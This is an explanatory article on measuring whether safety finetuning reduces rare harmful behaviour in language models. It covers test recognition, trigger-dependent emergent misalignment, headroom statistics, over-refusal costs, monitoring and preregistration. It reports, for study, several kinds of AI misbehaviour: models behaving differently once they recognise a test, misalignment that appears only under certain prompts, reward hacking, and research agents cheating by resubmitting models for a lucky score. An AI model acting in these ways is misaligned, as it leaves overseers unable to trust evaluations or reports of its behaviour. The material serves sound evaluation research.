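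More realistic tests reduce the problem but are sometimes less sensitive. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read those conversations and found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more mundane material. An evaluator could easily mistake the drop in drastic actions for better behaviour.

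In later work, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. The share of comparisons in which its audits were judged more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. Making a test more realistic therefore doesn't always raise the measured harm rate, even though recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

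### Failures that appear only in certain contexts

Safety finetuning can also stop a behaviour on the usual test prompts but not elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied this in models finetuned on insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy.

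The remedy seemed to work on the standard questions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. But when a system prompt told the models to write their answers to the same questions inside Python code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

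The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the set, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers took a GPT-4o model already finetuned on insecure code and gave it safety training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, it fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

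That tenfold difference is based on very few misaligned answers. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times in each of three training runs, which gives 2,400 answers, so the two rates correspond to about ten misaligned answers and about one. If the answers were independent, the difference would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. But in the finetuned model that Dubiński and colleagues examined question by question, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions, so the effective sample size is much smaller. The results for the mixed training data are far stronger evidence that such hidden failures exist.

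An evaluator who knows the training data can look for these failures by adding features of that data to the test prompts, but an outside evaluator may have to guess which features matter. Trying many possible triggers raises the risk of a false positive. If an evaluator tests 20 irrelevant triggers at the 5% significance level, an average of one will seem to matter by chance, so any trigger found this way needs a second test with new answers.

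## How should an evaluator decide whether a model has room to improve?

A model has measurable room to improve on a test if the largest gain it could realistically make exceeds the smallest gain the test can reliably detect. An evaluator can estimate both before training begins. Chen and colleagues chose the models for their study using a simpler rule, which would exclude almost every low baseline discussed so far.

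### A published rule for choosing models

In that study, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden to check whether the gains carried over.

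The researchers wanted models that still showed the failure they were studying, so they paired a model with a failure only if every safety benchmark met three conditions. The safest possible score is 1, so on a benchmark that just counts failures, a score of 0.9 means a harm rate of 10%.

| Condition | Reason | As a harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score below 0.9 | A higher score leaves too little room to improve | above 10% |
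| Baseline score above 0.05 | A score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability, which alignment training wouldn't supply | below 95% |
| At least 25 scorable cases | A smaller set gives too noisy a score | – |

Among the models that qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve. For a benchmark built from templates, they counted the underlying scenarios, so 25 scenarios with 20 variants each would count as 25 cases, not 500.

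The minimum of 25 cases is low. With 25 cases per model and a baseline harm rate of 50%, the test can reliably detect only a fall of about 35 percentage points or more. With a baseline of 10%, even a method that removed every failure would produce a significant result only about 3% of the time, because significance requires at least six baseline failures and the baseline model would rarely have that many. But the benchmarks averaged about 200 cases. At that size and a 10% baseline, the test can reliably detect a method that removes about 70% of the failures, so the ceiling of 0.9 is reasonable for a typical benchmark in the study.

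### Did the study test models with low baselines?

The researchers followed this rule and chose small open models that misbehaved often. They then tested larger models, which partly addresses the concern that the methods work only on small ones. In the audits below, a judge scored conversations from 1 to 10, where 1 is the safest.

| Model | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | Varied by failure | The methods found on smaller models still helped |
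| GLM-4-32B | Average audit score of 6.20 | 4.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Average audit score of 6.54 | 4.30 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Before most of its alignment training | Closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score |

Neither of the two large open models started near the safe end of the scale. Chen and colleagues write that most of the ten behaviours they audited started near that end, which is hard to reconcile with averages above 6. The results show that agents can find useful methods for larger models, but not that these methods help models that rarely fail.

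The Opus 4.8 experiment comes closest to testing a current commercial model. Training on about 2,400 examples produced by Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The released version was used only for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether another 2,400 examples would have improved it. The 65% also comes from the same kind of audit the agent was optimising for, and that audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

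### The share of headroom closed

Chen and colleagues measured each gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score:

share of headroom closed = (new score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score)

Chen and colleagues set the best possible score at 1 for every benchmark. On a benchmark that counts failures, this makes the share of headroom closed equal to the relative reduction in failures. They report that the share closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They caution that each figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

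The share of headroom closed becomes unstable when the baseline is already close to perfect. If a model fails 4 of 200 cases before training, failing 3 afterwards means it has closed 25% of its headroom, while failing 5 gives a result of −25%. Even without training, a model with a 2% harm rate would have failure counts that typically differ by about 2.8 between two fresh sets of 200 prompts, or 70% of the headroom.

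Averaging across benchmarks can make this worse. The researchers used a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of headroom closed and takes a root, so that a method had to improve every benchmark to score well. Suppose a method closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks, and on a third the model fails 4 of 200 cases both before and after finetuning. The overall score is zero, but it would be 54% if one of the four failures after finetuning were relabelled as a pass. For the larger models, the researchers averaged only the behaviours that improved, then multiplied by the share that had improved. If five of ten behaviours each improved by 40%, the score would be 20%.

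Education researchers have used the same formula, which they call normalized gain, for decades to compare how much students learn. It gives a class that goes from 40% to 70% the same result as one that goes from 90% to 95%. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared it with a measure that divides the gain by the spread of the scores, using data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They found that normalized gain favoured groups with high starting scores, though earlier studies disagreed about the direction of the bias. This evidence comes from students rather than language models, but dividing by the available room evidently doesn't make groups with different starting points comparable, so an evaluator who reports headroom should also give the raw counts.

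A method can also close a large share of the headroom on one benchmark without doing so on others. When agents optimised a single test of prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt injection tests.

### Estimating the room on one test

A fixed ceiling of 0.9 is too crude for a model with a baseline harm rate of 1% or 2%, because whether an improvement can be measured depends on the size of the test. Suppose an evaluator has 400 unrelated prompts for each model, and the judge flags 8 of the baseline's responses in a pilot run, a harm rate of 2%.

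The evaluator starts with the uncertainty in the baseline harm rate. The 95% Wilson interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%, and the plan may work only if the true rate is near one end of that range. The evaluator should also collect new baseline answers for the main comparison, to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

The lowest attainable harm rate is often above zero. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark to check that the labels were correct and that the test elicited the behaviour. That may be enough when a model fails often. But even if all 25 labels are correct, up to 11% of the labels in the full set could be wrong, at 95% confidence, far more than a 2% harm rate. When harm is rare, an evaluator can easily read every flagged response instead.

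Suppose a judge flags eight of 400 responses, a rate of 2%, and the evaluator finds that two of the eight are harmless and that reviewers can't agree about a third. If the judge makes the same mistakes after finetuning, the lowest attainable rate is about 0.5%, or 0.75% if the disputed prompt will always draw a flag. The room to improve is therefore 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points instead of 2. The evaluator should also assume an acceptable level of refusals when estimating the attainable rate, since a model that refuses everything would have the lowest rate.

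Next, the evaluator calculates the minimum detectable effect. For 400 prompts and a 2% baseline, the sample-size formula gives about 1.97 percentage points, so finetuning would have to remove nearly every failure for the test to detect the improvement reliably. Exact calculations give the chance of a significant result when the judge makes no mistakes.

| Effect of finetuning | New harm rate | Chance of a significant result |
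|---|---|---|
| Removes every failure | 0% | 81% |
| Removes three-quarters | 0.5% | 36% |
| Removes half | 1% | 13% |

Using the same prompts for both models would help only a little. Even if finetuning removed half of the failures and added none, a paired test would detect the change only about 21% of the time. If the baseline's true rate were 1%, the bottom of the interval, the chance of detecting an improvement would also be only 21%, even if finetuning removed every failure.

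The gap is at most 1.5 points once the judge's mistakes are included, which is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of almost 2 points. The model may well have room to improve, but this test can't show it.

### Run the test, enlarge it, change it or stop

The gap only gives the largest possible gain. The evaluator also needs to decide on the smallest gain worth detecting, because a test that can detect only the largest gain will usually miss a smaller one that still matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studying how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends a sample large enough to detect, with 95% power, the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 7,730 prompts per model at 95% power and 4,670 at 80%.

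| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The smallest gain worth detecting is within the gap and at least as large as the minimum detectable effect | Run the test |
| It is within the gap but too small to detect, and the evaluator can get enough unrelated prompts | Enlarge the test |
| It is larger than the gap, or the necessary number of prompts is unaffordable | Change the prompts, the judging or the unit of measurement |
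| No affordable test resembles the use that matters | Report that testing can't answer the question |

In the example, an evaluator who wants to detect a fall from 2% to 1% should enlarge the test to about 2,320 prompts per model. If the two false alarms remain, a method that removes every real failure lowers the measured rate from 2% to 0.5%, which takes about 860 prompts to detect. If people check every flagged response without knowing which model wrote it, the false alarms disappear. The same method then lowers the rate from 1.5% to zero, which takes about 530 prompts to detect.

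If more prompts aren't available, the evaluator might switch from single answers to long conversations, where failures are often more common. If the failure rate in those conversations is 20%, for example, detecting a fall to 10% takes only about 200 conversations per model. The result applies only to conversations of that kind, so the evaluator shouldn't present it as a halving of the 2% rate for single answers.

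An evaluator may still run a test that is too small, perhaps because it is a standard benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that reporting the minimum detectable effect then shows what a null result can support. After a null result on 400 prompts, an evaluator could report that finetuning probably didn't remove every failure, but not that it had no effect. The paper also recommends adding a margin when the calculation relies on a pilot estimate, as it does here.

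If no feasible test is large enough, Kaur recommends saying so in the report and naming the evidence that the developer relies on instead.

### When a rare failure matters

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to discuss statistical and practical significance separately, because whether a gain is large enough to measure is a different question from whether it is large enough to matter.

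To estimate how much a harm rate matters in practice, a developer can multiply it by the number of requests and the expected severity of each failure. If a model receives 10 million dangerous requests a year and responds harmfully to 0.1% of them, it produces 10,000 harmful responses a year, and halving the rate would prevent 5,000.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar figure that is easy to interpret, the number needed to harm, which is how many cases it takes to produce one additional failure. One way of splitting tasks among several model calls lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or one additional failure for about every 14 cases. By the same calculation, halving a 0.1% harm rate prevents one harmful response for every 2,000 dangerous requests.

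The severity of harmful responses can matter far more than their number. If one in a thousand leads to a death, preventing 5,000 a year saves five lives a year on average. If only one in a million contributes to a disaster, but the disaster kills a thousand people, the expected saving is also five lives a year. If the responses only repeat information available in any library, preventing them may save almost no one. The harm rate can be the same in all three cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence to estimate the chance that a response leads to real harm.

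The harm rate also has to be measured on requests like those the model receives in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability that 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that it varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Multiplying a benchmark's harm rate by a product's total traffic could therefore give an estimate of harmful responses that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

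The developer has to weigh the benefit against the harmless requests that the model would newly refuse. Suppose the same model receives a billion harmless requests a year, and the training raises its refusal rate on them from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds a million needless refusals, or 200 for each harmful response prevented. Most people would accept that ratio to prevent help with a weapon, but few would accept it to prevent a rude joke. The increase is also difficult to detect, since a test would need about 23,500 harmless prompts per model.

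Refusals were the main obstacle in the longer runs by Chen and colleagues. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 on their combined measure of headroom closed. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They rejected 73 methods in that run, 69 at least partly for this reason. In a separate experiment on HarmBench, the methods that failed the refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Much of the apparent room to improve may therefore be available only to a model that refuses more.

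Lost capability belongs in the same calculation. A model that completes a smaller share of ordinary tasks imposes a cost on every user.

### Whether to continue training or turn to monitoring

When a model's harm rate is already low, a developer can train the model further or monitor its use, usually with a classifier that checks requests and responses and blocks the harmful ones.

Further training can take relatively few examples, such as the 2,400 used for Opus 4.8, and it adds no checks to each response afterwards. It also protects people who use copies of the model that the developer doesn't control and can't monitor. A low harm rate on one test doesn't mean the model is safe on others. Claude Opus 5, for example, failed far more often in long conversations about self-harm than on single requests, so training aimed at those conversations would have plenty of room for measurable improvement.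 If that training works without increasing refusals, a developer can reasonably expect some benefit in ordinary use, even if it is too small to measure.

The argument for monitoring is that evaluators eventually can't tell whether more training helps or hurts. When no practical test can detect a further gain, none can detect an equally small loss either, and each round of training risks new refusals or failures. Returns may also diminish. Chen and colleagues audited four of the methods their agents had found for reducing deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered the score to 5.4 and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. They audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat diminishing returns as an open question.

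Monitoring can also block many harmless responses when harm is rare. In the example with 10,000 harmful responses a year, a classifier that catches 90% of them would stop 9,000. But if it also flags 0.1% of harmless responses, it would stop about a million of them, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The developer would need to add a second, more careful check before blocking anything, or accept about as many interruptions as the extra training caused.

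Unlike a test set, a monitor records real use, and a product with millions of users supplies enough cases to find failures that a benchmark of 400 prompts would miss. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that reliably elicits it. Failures found by monitoring could then give developers a baseline harm rate high enough to measure improvement from training, which the original test did not provide.

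Training is the better use of effort while at least one realistic test still produces failures often enough to measure, because the developer can see what the training does. Once the harm rate on every realistic test is too low to measure a change, effort is usually better spent on monitoring, unless people can run the model without the monitor.

### What to fix before the test

An evaluator who sees the results before settling on a plan can choose the benchmark, judge or margin that makes them look best. Preregistration prevents this by having the evaluator record the plan before collecting data. Kaur recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the smallest rates they intend to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. According to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), machine learning conferences don't require preregistration, and NeurIPS,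 one of the largest, doesn't mention it in its checklist. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

Preregistration doesn't prevent every mistake, but it lets readers see what changed in a study's plan and why. Gringras's preregistered study compared six models in four configurations on four benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses and a margin of two percentage points fixed in advance. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall, so Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

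In that study, replacing the language model judge with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The plan should also say when testing will stop. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks researchers how they handled optional stopping and multiple comparisons. If an evaluator checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant one, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, provided there are enough failures for the normal approximation to hold. Automated researchers can also exploit repeated testing. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

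A study of safety finetuning can apply a strict significance threshold to the claim that training reduced harm and a lenient one to signs that it caused harm. This follows two recommendations that seem to conflict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, to prevent false discoveries. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks, and asks researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results. At the stricter threshold, showing that the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 7,920 prompts per model.

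If a clean result will decide whether to release a model, the evaluator should also state how much evidence that result must provide. Kaur derives the threshold from two judgements:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Here L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, O₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, and τ is the fraction to which the test must reduce those odds. As calculated earlier, with L at 100 and even odds, an evaluator needs about 9,200 prompts without a failure to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. With prior odds of one to nine, the evaluator needs only about 4,800. A developer could therefore nearly halve the required test by choosing more optimistic prior odds, which is a good reason to publish L and O₀ before testing.

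### What to report afterwards

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials. To fix this, Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, filled in separately for each model and type of harm. The table applies the template's main fields to the 400-prompt example, supposing that the baseline again gave 8 harmful responses and the finetuned model gave 3, each to its own prompts. The table also compares the two models, which a template for clean results doesn't need to do.

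| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Practical help with fraud, requested openly by an ordinary user |
| Procedure and unit | Fixed prompts, with one answer to one prompt as the unit |
| Failures and trials | 8 of 400 before finetuning, 3 of 400 after |
| Effective sample size | 400, because the prompts are unrelated |
| Minimum detectable effect, fixed in advance | 2 percentage points with 80% power, two-sided |
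| Upper bound on the new harm rate | 1.9%, at 95% confidence |
| Difference between the models | A fall of 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.5 (p = 0.22) |
| Supported claim | The new model's harm rate on such prompts is probably below 1.9%, but the test can't show whether finetuning lowered it |

The template also has a row called "observed power", by which Kaur means the power to detect the effect that the evaluator chose in advance. The name is easy to misread because some researchers instead calculate power from the difference they measured. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) omits that figure because it follows directly from the p-value and adds no evidence about a null result. For example, a result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

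Other fields describe properties that sample size doesn't measure, such as whether the model responds consistently to rephrased prompts, how well it handles unfamiliar attacks, how often adaptive attacks succeed on safe and unsafe reference models, and how closely the prompts resemble real use. For safety finetuning, the report should also include the refusal rate on harmless requests and the change in capability, each with its own minimum detectable effect.

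Publishing every detail of an evaluation could help attackers and let developers train on the test set. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep private test sets and assess whether each evaluation is large and varied enough for the claim it supports. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes host a secure registry, where reviewers could examine an evaluation plan before testing begins without making its dangerous details public.
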